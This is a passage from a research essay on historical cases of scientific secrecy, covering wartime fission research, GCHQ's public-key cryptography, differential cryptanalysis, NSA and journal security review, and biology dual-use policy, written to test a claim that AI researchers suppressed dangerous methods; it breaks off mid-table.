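German scientists measured graphite themselves. In a report of January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons to be a useful moderator. The error probably came from impurities in their graphite. Atom for atom, boron absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as strongly as carbon, so five boron atoms among a million carbon atoms double the absorption. The Germans turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it.

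Weart writes that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The historian Mark Walker has argued against some popular accounts that say outright that the secret stopped a German reactor. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out in 1941 that impurities could explain the bad result. According to Walker, the army understood this but judged that pure enough graphite would cost too much. Heavy water was already coming from a plant in occupied Norway.

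Walker's version fits the rest of the German project, which received far less money than the American one. At most, the secret kept Bothe's mistake from being corrected. With a firm American figure, the army might have decided that pure graphite was worth paying for. The secrecy also hurt some of the people the Americans would have liked to help. French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water as well, and the British followed them down the same wrong track.

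In July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote to Szilard, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had the same idea and suggested to the German army that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for explosives. Withholding Turner's paper had kept the idea from Germany for weeks.

### Flerov notices the gap

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, and announced it in the *Physical Review*. Ptak, a bookseller, notes that the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists, yet it dropped out of public view.

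Two years later Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, saw some recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. He concluded that Western physicists were working on a bomb. In April 1942, according to the encyclopedia entry *Georgy Flerov*, he wrote to Stalin about the silence in America, Britain and Germany and urged him to build "the uranium bomb without delay".

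During the war, TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice. Anyone who had followed physics before the war could see which topics physicists had stopped publishing on.

It is less clear how much the letter mattered. Bellovin's *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011) calls the missing papers arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to go ahead. But an archive summary accompanying a letter by Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, says that both scientists and intelligence reports pushed Stalin into starting a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Flerov was back from the front in 1943, once spies had confirmed the Western project.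 Soviet agents had been sending reports from Britain since 1941, with technical details that could not be inferred from missing papers. Bellovin therefore probably gives Flerov too much credit, but he is still right that silence can hide the details of a result while revealing that the subject is worth pursuing.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies spent a lot of money delivering keys safely. James Ellis worked for GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces his inspiration for encryption without a shared key to a wartime idea at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The person receiving a call could add noise to the line to drown out the conversation for an eavesdropper, then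 subtract the noise. Because the receiver takes part in the encryption, the sender needs no secret.

Ellis described his idea in two internal papers in 1970. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, explains it with padlocks. Bob leaves open padlocks at the post office, Alice locks a box with one, and only Bob has the key. Ellis needed a mathematical function that worked like the padlock, but neither he nor his colleagues could find one.

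Clifford Cocks, a recent Cambridge graduate, found one in 1973. It was essentially the method now known as RSA, and Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988), describes the public version. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with a number a. To send a message m, the sender computes:

c = mᵃ mod n

"Mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The receiver recovers the message as cˣ mod n, where x is a number chosen so that a × x is one more than a multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 3, q = 11 and a = 3, then n is 33 and x can be 7. The message 4 is encrypted as 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Finding x requires p and q, and nobody knows a fast way to recover them from a very large n on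 an ordinary computer.

In 1974 Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different solution. Two people openly agree on a number g and a prime p. One picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, and the other picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, mod p, so both get gᵃᵇ mod p, which they can use as a key.

GCHQ then did very little with this work and did not publish it. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks said that the agency thought seriously about using his method but decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, gave the general reason for not publishing, which was that most scientists gain by publishing first, while cryptography is worth most when adversaries know least about it. LinuxSecurity's *The Birth of Public-Key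 Cryptography by GCHQ's Pioneering Scientists* adds that the agency wanted to hide how closely it worked with the NSA, its American counterpart. Both reasons concern the state's interests rather than a researcher's fear that the method itself would do harm.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the public-key idea in 1976, with a key exchange very similar to Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found RSA in 1977. So the general idea stayed secret for six years, Cocks's method for four and Williamson's for two. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had been working towards the same idea on his own, and none of these academics seems to have had any hint from GCHQ.

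The agency took much longer to reveal that it had been first. It published Ellis's history in December 1997, a few days after he died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* describes this as the first of six papers, written between 1970 and 1987, and reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. Baker (2016), in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*, dates the release of the two original 1970 papers to March 2016, forty-six years after Ellis wrote them. An intelligence agency's claim about its own past success deserves some suspicion, but a secret NSA review from 1986 provides independent support. The review, which *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) reproduces in part, already credited Ellis, Cocks and Williamson.

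Outsiders had almost no information in the meantime. The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* recounts that Diffie met Ellis in 1982, and that Ellis would say only "you did more with it than we did". This was fair, because GCHQ had the ideas first, but academics and companies put them to everyday use in online payments and passwords.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The longest-lasting of these secrets was a method for breaking codes. In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977 for civilian use. DES uses a key of 56 bits (zeros and ones) to scramble data in blocks of 64 bits, over sixteen rounds. In each round, eight small lookup tables called S-boxes each turn six bits into four. Everything else in DES is simple arithmetic, so its security depends heavily on those tables.

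Someone who follows a single message through the rounds soon gets lost, because bits of the unknown key mix with it at every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by following two messages at once. Write ⊕ for the operation that compares two bits and gives one if they differ and zero if they match. If a and b are the corresponding parts of the two messages and k is a piece of the key, then:

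(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out of the difference, so an attacker can choose pairs of messages with a particular difference and predict, with some probability, the difference each S-box will output. For one input difference in DES's first S-box, a single output difference occurs in eight of the thirty-two possible pairs. When the predicted pattern holds through to the end of the encryption, it reveals something about the key.

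Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed that the IBM team, to which he had belonged, knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. They called it the "T attack" and designed the S-boxes to resist it. They limited each output difference to at most eight of the thirty-two pairs, a probability of one in four, and arranged the wiring so that any pattern had to pass through many S-boxes. A pattern that passes through twenty has at most a (1/4)²⁰ chance of surviving, or about one in a trillion. A differential attack on full DES therefore needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

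IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons behind its design. After discussions with the NSA, the team decided that publishing the reasons would reveal the technique, which works against many other ciphers, and that the United States would then lose an advantage over other countries. In Steven Levy's account, as relayed in an encyclopedia article hosted by SolarSPELL, the NSA asked IBM to keep the technique secret. In both accounts, the researchers had found a powerful method, recognised that it was dangerous and withheld it, which makes this one of the closest parallels to what the suppression claim describes.

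Outside researchers took about fifteen years to rediscover the method. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a Japanese cipher in 1988, the same year Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their own investigation. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES at a conference without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published a version of the method in 1990. That July, Biham and Shamir reported in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990) that they could break an eight-round DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Two or three groups had found the method at almost the same time, after a long period in which apparently no outsider had.

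People could tell that something was being kept secret, because IBM would not explain the S-boxes, but many wrongly suspected a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read everybody's messages. The Senate's intelligence committee investigated and reported in 1978 that the agency had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Outsiders also worked out several of the design rules by studying the S-boxes. The real explanation became clear only after Biham and Shamir had worked out the attack and could see how well DES resisted it. Coppersmith had an obvious interest in defending his own cipher, and he admits to strong opinions about it. But anyone can now test the S-boxes, and they resist the attack far better than randomly chosen ones would.

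### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

The NSA also tried to restrain people outside its control. Its one strong legal tool was the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If the head of a defence agency thought disclosing an invention would damage national security, the Patent Office had to order the inventor to keep it secret. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) counted more than 41,000 requests for secrecy orders from the armed services' patent board over forty years, and found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

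In April 1978 two of these orders went to civilians working on cryptography. One covered an encryption device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he told anyone but federal agents how it worked. The other covered a cheap voice scrambler for citizens' band radio, invented by Carl Nicolai and others in Seattle. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the inventors had waited nearly six months to hear about their patent, and the order did not explain who wanted secrecy or why.

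Both cases caused an uproar. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error, because the material was already in print. He had approved Nicolai's himself after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security.

The year before, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer had written to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers at a forthcoming symposium might break the arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, and the Senate committee accepted that he had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, although professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would offer support if there was trouble. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that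 it would not pay for parts of his research because the NSA wanted to fund them. Adleman refused the agency's money, and the foundation funded him a few months later.

Inman wanted a calmer arrangement. At his urging, the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, which rejected compulsory review and in 1981 recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency could ask for changes, deletions or delays, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought weak civilian cryptography was the greater risk to the country, and he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

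The NSA asked for few changes to the papers it received. Wallerstein counts about 46 papers by 1982, of which the agency thought two had implications for national security. Landau counts 35 over the same period and says the agency requested changes in two. The totals may differ because they come from different months, but in both counts the agency had concerns about around 5% of the papers. By the beginning of 1988 it had received more than 500. It would no longer give exact figures, and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher left work unpublished at the NSA's request.

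These figures may mean that academics rarely found anything that worried the NSA, or that people with worrying results didn't send them in. The agency feared the second possibility, and specifically that it might miss a "blockbuster" paper. It was also reviewing an unusually small field, with a few dozen researchers and fewer than a hundred papers a year. Bellovin, a computer security researcher, thinks the scheme failed to slow research, and the growth in submissions from 35 or 46 to more than 500 suggests he is right.

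Legal orders did little to keep a result secret once it was out. In July 1986 Shamir and two Israeli colleagues applied for an American patent on a way of proving your identity without revealing your secret code. The Army obtained a secrecy order in January 1987. The order required them to warn every American who had heard about the work, but they had spent the previous summer lecturing on it in Israel, Europe and the United States. After protests from computer scientists and a call from a *New York Times* reporter, the government withdrew the order within two days. Shamir believed the NSA had helped behind the scenes to get it removed.

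### How long the secrets lasted

| Discovery | Who held it | Legal force behind the secrecy | People in the know | Years until independent rediscovery | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons, March 1939 | Columbia University | None | Perhaps a few dozen | None; Joliot's group published first | Letters and cables |
| A reactor needs only the right moderator, 1939–40 | Groups in four countries | Wartime secrecy in France and Germany, none in America | A small group in each country | Less than one | Missing papers |
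| Graphite absorbs few neutrons, 1940 | Columbia, then the American government | None at first, wartime law later | A handful at first | About one, if Hanle's work counts | Missing papers, which Flerov noticed |
| A reactor can make plutonium, May 1940 | Turner, Szilard and Breit's committee | None at first, wartime law later | A handful at first | Less than one | McMillan and Abelson's letter |
| The public-key idea, 1970 | GCHQ, later also the NSA | Official Secrets Act | Unknown, apparently few | Six | Almost none |
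| The RSA method, 1973 | GCHQ, later also the NSA | Official Secrets Act | Unknown, apparently few | Four | Almost none |
| Key exchange, 1974 | GCHQ, later also the NSA | Official Secrets Act | Unknown, apparently few | Two | Almost none |
| Differential cryptanalysis, by 1974 | IBM and the NSA | IBM's authority over its staff, backed by the NSA | At least ten at IBM, unknown at the NSA | Fourteen to sixteen | Unexplained S-boxes, unusually resistant to the attack |

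The table covers only secrets that came out. A discovery made in 1970 and kept secret ever since would not appear in it, so the typical secret may last longer than these did. Rediscovery is also hard to date when later researchers reach a result gradually, as den Boer, Biham and Shamir did.

Secrecy held best when few people knew the result, a state or an employer could punish them for talking, and hardly anyone outside was working on the same problem. Szilard's 1939 plan had none of these advantages. It needed the consent of physicists in several countries, and it failed when one refused. Breit's committee succeeded a year later. It had no power to punish anyone, but every important editor helped it, the war frightened everyone involved, and the government soon controlled the funding.

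How long a result stays secret seems to depend most on the number of capable outsiders. Few people knew of GCHQ's discoveries, criminal law barred them from talking, and neither leaks nor spies exposed the work. GCHQ still lost its lead within six years because a handful of academics had become interested in the same question. The T attack stayed secret longer, in a field where few civilians knew how to attack a modern cipher. Once enough of them did, several discovered it within about two years.

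Bellovin also tried to keep a result secret, but without government backing. Around 1990 he discovered a way to feed false addresses to the system that directs internet traffic. He thought it was too dangerous to publish and shared the paper only with trusted colleagues and an emergency response centre. The attack was eventually used, and he never learned whether somebody had leaked it, stolen it or found it independently. He then published the paper and concluded that he had been wrong to wait, because the delay had mainly held up the defences.

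## How often has review in biology kept results unpublished?

Biologists have argued about dangerous research for half a century and have paused risky experiments several times, but they have hardly ever kept a finished result unpublished. Their best-known attempts to do so quickly became public. These arguments have taken place mostly in peacetime and without the government controls that backed the physicists' silence on fission.

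### A pause on experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was among the first. He planned to put DNA from a virus that can cause cancer in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, colleagues talked him out of it because the altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory. Berg still published his technique for joining the DNA in 1972.

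In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg wrote an open letter asking biologists everywhere to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* calls the letter a first in the history of science. Leo Szilard's private appeal of 1939, by contrast, would have stopped publication but not experiments.

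Biologists kept to the moratorium, although some disagreed with it. In February 1975 scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift it. The organisers invited twelve journalists, possibly because they feared accusations of a cover-up so soon after the Watergate scandal. The meeting agreed that most of the research could go ahead under strict safety rules, but that experiments with highly pathogenic organisms or toxic genes should remain forbidden. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, required its grant holders to follow the rules, many of which it relaxed over the following decades. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", but that caution had been sensible when they had no data.

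A moratorium holds back knowledge, because experiments nobody runs produce no results to publish. But anyone could read about the techniques during those seven months, and everyone in the field knew which experiments had stopped and why.

### The editors' statement

Journals began reviewing finished papers for security risks much later. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) traces the change to 2001. Early that year, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents reported making an unexpectedly lethal mousepox virus. Critics worried that the paper could help somebody make smallpox deadlier. That autumn, somebody mailed anthrax to members of Congress and journalists. Several people warned biologists that if they did not propose their own controls, the government might impose harsher ones.

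In January 2003 scientists, officials and security experts discussed the problem at a public workshop in Washington. Schatz, in *Science publishing versus security*, quotes the White House science adviser, John Marburger, as warning, "We can outlaw biological weapons but not the knowledge to make them". A month later 32 people, most of them journal editors, issued the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). The signatories included a manager from the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons.

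The group agreed that an editor might sometimes conclude that the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighed the benefits to society, and that the authors should then modify the paper or the journal should not publish it. The signatories also said that papers must contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, though the same detail can make a paper dangerous. They admitted that they could not define dangerous information with a list. Fourteen years later, the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) noted that editors still had no agreed guidelines for deciding when to modify or reject a paper.

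The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reports that Ron Atlas, president of the American Society for Microbiology, told reporters one country could not do this alone. Yet Rappert describes the editors as largely American, and other countries took up the idea to varying degrees.

### Three papers in 16,000

Nobody collects figures from all journals on papers that editors rejected or changed for security reasons. Rappert brings together the best figures, which come from two large publishers and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity.

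| Reviewer | Period | Submissions | Flagged for security | Share flagged | Rejected for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | After the 2003 statement | 16,000 | 3 | 0.02% | Apparently none |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology papers | 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0.04% | None |
| Wellcome Trust, grant proposals | To the end of 2006 | Unknown | 3 | Unknown | None |
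| Wellcome Trust, grant proposals | 2009 to early 2014 | Unknown | 2 | Unknown | None |

The microbiology journals gave extra security review to about one manuscript in 5,300. The Nature group flagged about one in 2,600 and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust turned down the last two proposals in the table, but on scientific grounds.

Zero rejections in 74,000 papers doesn't prove that the true rate was zero. If editors reject each paper with probability *r*, the chance of seeing no rejections at all is:

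(1 − r)⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰

This is below 5% when *r* is more than about 3 ÷ 74,000, or one in 25,000, so the Nature group's underlying rate was probably lower than that.

Most of these manuscripts had nothing to do with dangerous pathogens, so the shares are smaller than they would be for a high-risk field. In the NSA's review of cryptography, a single sensitive field, the share was over a hundred times as high. The biology figures are still surprisingly low, given that the American government spent billions of dollars on defence against biological weapons after 2001, and much of that money paid for civilian research of the kind most likely to cause concern.

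Most journals made little effort to find dual-use papers. David Resnik and colleagues at an American government health institute surveyed 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that about twelve of them (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and about nine had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor who had never heard the term had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use.

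The American government also had a panel for hard cases, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board separated ordinary dual-use research, which covers nearly all of biology, from "dual-use research of concern", work whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. It reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. One described the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 40 million people. The board approved the paper but suggested changes, and *Science* published it without those changes.

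Another paper from 2005 presented a mathematical model of a bioterrorist attack on the milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had accepted it and sent proofs to reporters when a senior health official objected in writing. The journal delayed publication while its representatives met with the government. The Academy's council then decided to publish the paper as accepted, with a commentary by the Academy's president. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists later disputes over research on bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Those disputes also ended in publication.

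### The bird flu papers

The board came closest to suppressing a result in its review of two papers on H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams with American government funding found that the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

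Fouchier described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. His team submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's submitted to *Nature*. The government asked the board to review both manuscripts, and in December the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit details that would let somebody repeat the work. Only people with a proven need to know would receive the full versions.

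That recommendation was immediately hard to carry out because nobody could say who should decide which people needed to know. One of the laboratories was Dutch and one of the journals was international, and according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* no authority was both able and willing to control the distribution. American policy didn't help either, because under a 1985 presidential directive the results of basic research should be either open or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* notes that classifying the H5N1 work was impractical because the researchers had done it in the open. Fouchier and Kawaoka also argued that earlier publications already pointed towards their findings.

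In January 2012 about forty flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary pause in this kind of experiment. It lasted about a year. In February experts at a World Health Organization meeting heard unpublished information about the work and concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full once somebody had worked out how to explain the research to the public.

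The board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The board said new information made the work look less immediately useful to an attacker and more useful for public health. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about four and six months after the board had asked for the cuts.

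Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter leaked to the press that the board's decision process had shown a "bias toward finding a solution" that would get everyone out of a difficult situation. He had been on the losing side, so he had some reason to find fault with the process. But the board had never settled on a way to weigh benefits against risks, and full publication must have seemed more attractive because there was no workable system for sharing the details privately.

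The board had no legal power to stop the papers. Although its members were respected, the government had paid for the research, and the feared outcome was a pandemic, the board could not keep the details out of print for more than a few months.

### A toxin sequence

Researchers had more success withholding information when they chose to do so themselves. In 2013 a team at California's health department announced a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. The new type seemed to have no treatment. After consulting several federal agencies, the team left the toxin's genetic sequence out of its two papers and out of the international databases where biologists normally deposit sequences. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to publish on those terms.

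The researchers planned to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed, and it was released after other scientists found that existing antitoxins worked against the new type. Among the well-documented cases in biology, this one most resembles the suppression claim, because researchers had a result they thought dangerous and withheld the crucial part. But they announced the discovery in their papers, the journal published an editorial about the omission, and *Scientific American* reported it, so anyone interested in botulism knew that a sequence existed and who had it.

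*Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have occasionally persuaded authors to remove or change details in other papers. Counting only rejections therefore understates how much review changes what people can read.

### What the counts leave out

The counts also leave out work that researchers never submitted. In 2007 the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the National Research Council surveyed the association's members with an interest in the life sciences. Nearly one in six respondents said that worries about bioterrorism had led them to change their research in some way, such as whether they did a project, whom they worked with or how they described the results.

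This survey is probably the best evidence in biology of quiet restraint on a large scale, but it is still weak. Only 16% of the people contacted completed it, and those who worried about bioterrorism were probably more likely to do so. Choosing a different collaborator is also much less drastic than hiding a discovery. Still, the survey suggests that researchers in a field can exercise a good deal of caution that journal editors never see.

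Reviewers may also fail to recognise dangerous papers. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for them among 52,713 biology preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for a journal's review. They first searched titles and abstracts for terms from government control lists, which left 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. A language model then scored the 1,000 most recent of these and flagged 114 as possible dual-use research of concern. If the other papers on the shortlist were similar, that would be about 0.5% of all the preprints:

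0.045 × 0.114 ≈ 0.005

This is about thirteen times the share the Nature group flagged. But the language model applied a much looser test than an editor would, and it did not see the methods sections, where most of the dangerous detail would be. No experts checked its scores on a large scale. When Sharma and colleagues gave the same papers to a second model, the average score was about a sixth as high. They say they measured what information is available, not whether anybody could use it to cause harm. Their results give some reason to think that journals miss papers that deserve a second look, but every paper the study flagged was already public.

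### Is it worth reviewing finished papers?

Even with such low numbers, review may be worthwhile, because a single paper could do enormous damage. Suppose a paper has a one in a million chance of helping somebody cause a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is ten deaths, which would justify a lot of inconvenience for the authors. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is a hundredth of a death, and the medical benefits of publishing could easily outweigh it.

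Nobody knows how to tell these two papers apart. A reviewer would have to guess who might want to misuse the work, whether they had the skill to repeat it, and what defences would exist by then. Few biologists know much about terrorists' plans, and there have been too few biological attacks to estimate a rate. Rappert also points out that reviewers tend to assume that research will bring benefits but demand evidence for the risks. This makes them likely to approve publication almost regardless of the paper.

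The prospect of review could also discourage people from submitting dangerous details. The botulinum team asked for advice before publishing, and other researchers may have dropped a project or left something out because they expected questions. That would be a benefit of review, but we can't tell from the 2007 survey whether people acted because of journal policies or their own consciences.

The strongest argument against relying on journals is that they see the work late, as a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink pointed out in 2003. By the time authors submit a manuscript, they have often discussed the results with colleagues and presented them at meetings, as Fouchier later did in Malta. They also need publications for their careers, which gives them a strong reason to resist attempts to withhold their results. The committee therefore wanted institutions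 to review certain experiments before they began, with journals as a second check.

Authors can also avoid a strict journal by trying another one or posting a preprint. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) cites an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting papers, but that screening varies widely. The medical server medRxiv used to decline work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, on safety grounds. During the COVID-19 pandemic it began accepting papers on the new coronavirus, because researchers needed to learn about variants quickly. Authors can still publish elsewhere if a server declines their preprint.

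Public rules about what to reject can help an attacker. A commenter quoted in *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a project proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, generally supported screening but warned that specific criteria could become a list of the ideas experts consider most dangerous. Rejected papers could cause the same problem if they all ended up in one other place. Vague criteria avoid giving attackers such a list, but they make it harder for editors to decide consistently.

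Publication seems a poor stage for stopping dangerous research. Review may still be worth the modest effort, since it occasionally catches a detail that authors are willing to remove. Smith and Sandbrink prefer oversight at the planning stage, plus databases that give vetted researchers access to sensitive data. Somebody would have to decide who qualifies for access, and the plan to restrict the H5N1 details failed because of that problem.

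### Rules for experiments

American policy has increasingly focused on experiments as well. In March 2012, during the H5N1 dispute, the government issued rules for federally funded research that covered seven types of experiment with fifteen dangerous pathogens and toxins. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments, which might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) observed that the debate had largely moved from biosecurity, which means keeping knowledge and materials from people who would misuse them, to biosafety, which means preventing accidents. Secrecy does little to prevent accidents, because a virus can escape from a laboratory whether or not anyone publishes the research.

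In February 2022 the government asked its biosecurity board to re-examine the rules (Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues, 2023, *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*). In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that was to take effect a year later. It covered many more pathogens and required researchers and their institutions to identify risky work before starting. For the riskiest projects, the funding agency would then have to approve a plan for reducing the dangers, and the plan could limit how researchers communicated their results.

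On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready, and cut off funding for such work in countries including China and Iran. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. The White House missed its deadline in early September 2025. In May 2026, Sharma and colleagues still took their categories from the 2024 policy.

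These rules can keep research from producing results, and an institution might quietly abandon a project to avoid the paperwork. But the government published the rules, and scientists argued about them openly. The 2025 order also called for more public reporting of gain-of-function research.

In December 2024, 38 scientists went further and asked their colleagues not to create a whole type of organism, mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They thought nobody could make one for at least a decade, and asked funders not to support attempts unless strong evidence emerged that mirror bacteria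 would be safe.

Some signatories had a direct interest in the research, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up after studying the risks. Like the AI researchers in the suppression claim, she saw a danger in her own work and stopped. But she and her colleagues also published a technical report of about 300 pages explaining their reasons, because they needed to persuade other laboratories to stop too. If nobody has made mirror bacteria thirty years from now, historians will be able to read why in *Science*. The suppression claim requires restraint among AI researchers that was much wider and left no comparable record.

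## Could many independent researchers have kept a dangerous method hidden?

We know about the secrets of wartime physicists and British cryptographers because those secrets came out. A scientist who hid a dangerous discovery perfectly would leave nothing for historians to find. Members of LessWrong raised this problem in 2013, while discussing scientists who had worried about how other people would use their work. One reader said that hardly any of these scientists had managed to stop anything. Others answered that history could not look much different, because nobody notices a technology that someone has kept hidden.

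John Napier, the Scottish inventor of logarithms, supposedly designed a devastating new kind of artillery around 1600 and refused to reveal how it worked. We know about it only because he told people he had a secret. Because he didn't publish the design, nobody can say whether his secrecy delayed artillery by fifty years or not at all.

### What a missing record can tell us

This is the best argument for the suppression claim, and part of it is right. Known attempts at secrecy are a biased sample, because failed attempts are much more likely to become known than successful ones. So the lack of a known case of someone hiding a powerful AI method is only weak evidence that nobody did.

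How strongly a lack of evidence counts against secrecy depends on how many people would have had to hide something. Suppose each attempt to hide a discovery has a one in five chance of leaving some trace, such as a letter, a suspicious colleague or a late confession. The chance that *n* independent attempts all leave no trace is then 0.8ⁿ, which is about 51% for three attempts and 0.1% for thirty. The one in five figure is only an illustration, but a lack of traces is generally much more likely with a few hidden discoveries than with dozens.

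This argument answers an objection to the suppression claim but adds no evidence for it, because the record would also be empty if nobody had hidden anything. Someone could use the same reasoning to defend a belief in a hidden proof that intelligent machines are impossible.

Secrets also tend to lose their purpose. Someone who had secretly worked out deep learning in 1995 would have had no safety reason to stay quiet after 2012, when it was widely used, and would have had a good reason to claim credit. GCHQ made such a claim in 1997 about public-key cryptography, which it had developed in secret. AI researchers argue bitterly about who was first, yet nobody seems to have come forward with dated records of a hidden method and an explanation of why they hid it. Some potential claimants may have died or signed confidentiality agreements, so the lack of claims is some evidence against hidden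 discoveries but isn't conclusive.

### Would somebody have talked?

In 2014 another LessWrong member argued that nobody can keep such things quiet for long without the force of law, and often not even then. The member's examples included Scientology and some branches of Wicca, which make people wait years, pay large sums or swear alarming oaths before they learn the deepest secrets. Anyone can now find versions of those secrets online in minutes. Someone replied that the recipe for Coca-Cola has been much harder to find. The people who know that recipe profit from keeping it secret, whereas researchers usually benefit from publishing.

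Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. His formula for a group of constant size is:

L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

L is the probability that the secret comes out within *t* years, N is the number of people who know it, and *p* is each person's chance of giving it away in a given year. The chance that nobody gives it away in a year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one person does. Grimes treats this as the yearly rate of leaks.

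He estimated *p* from three scandals, assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year |
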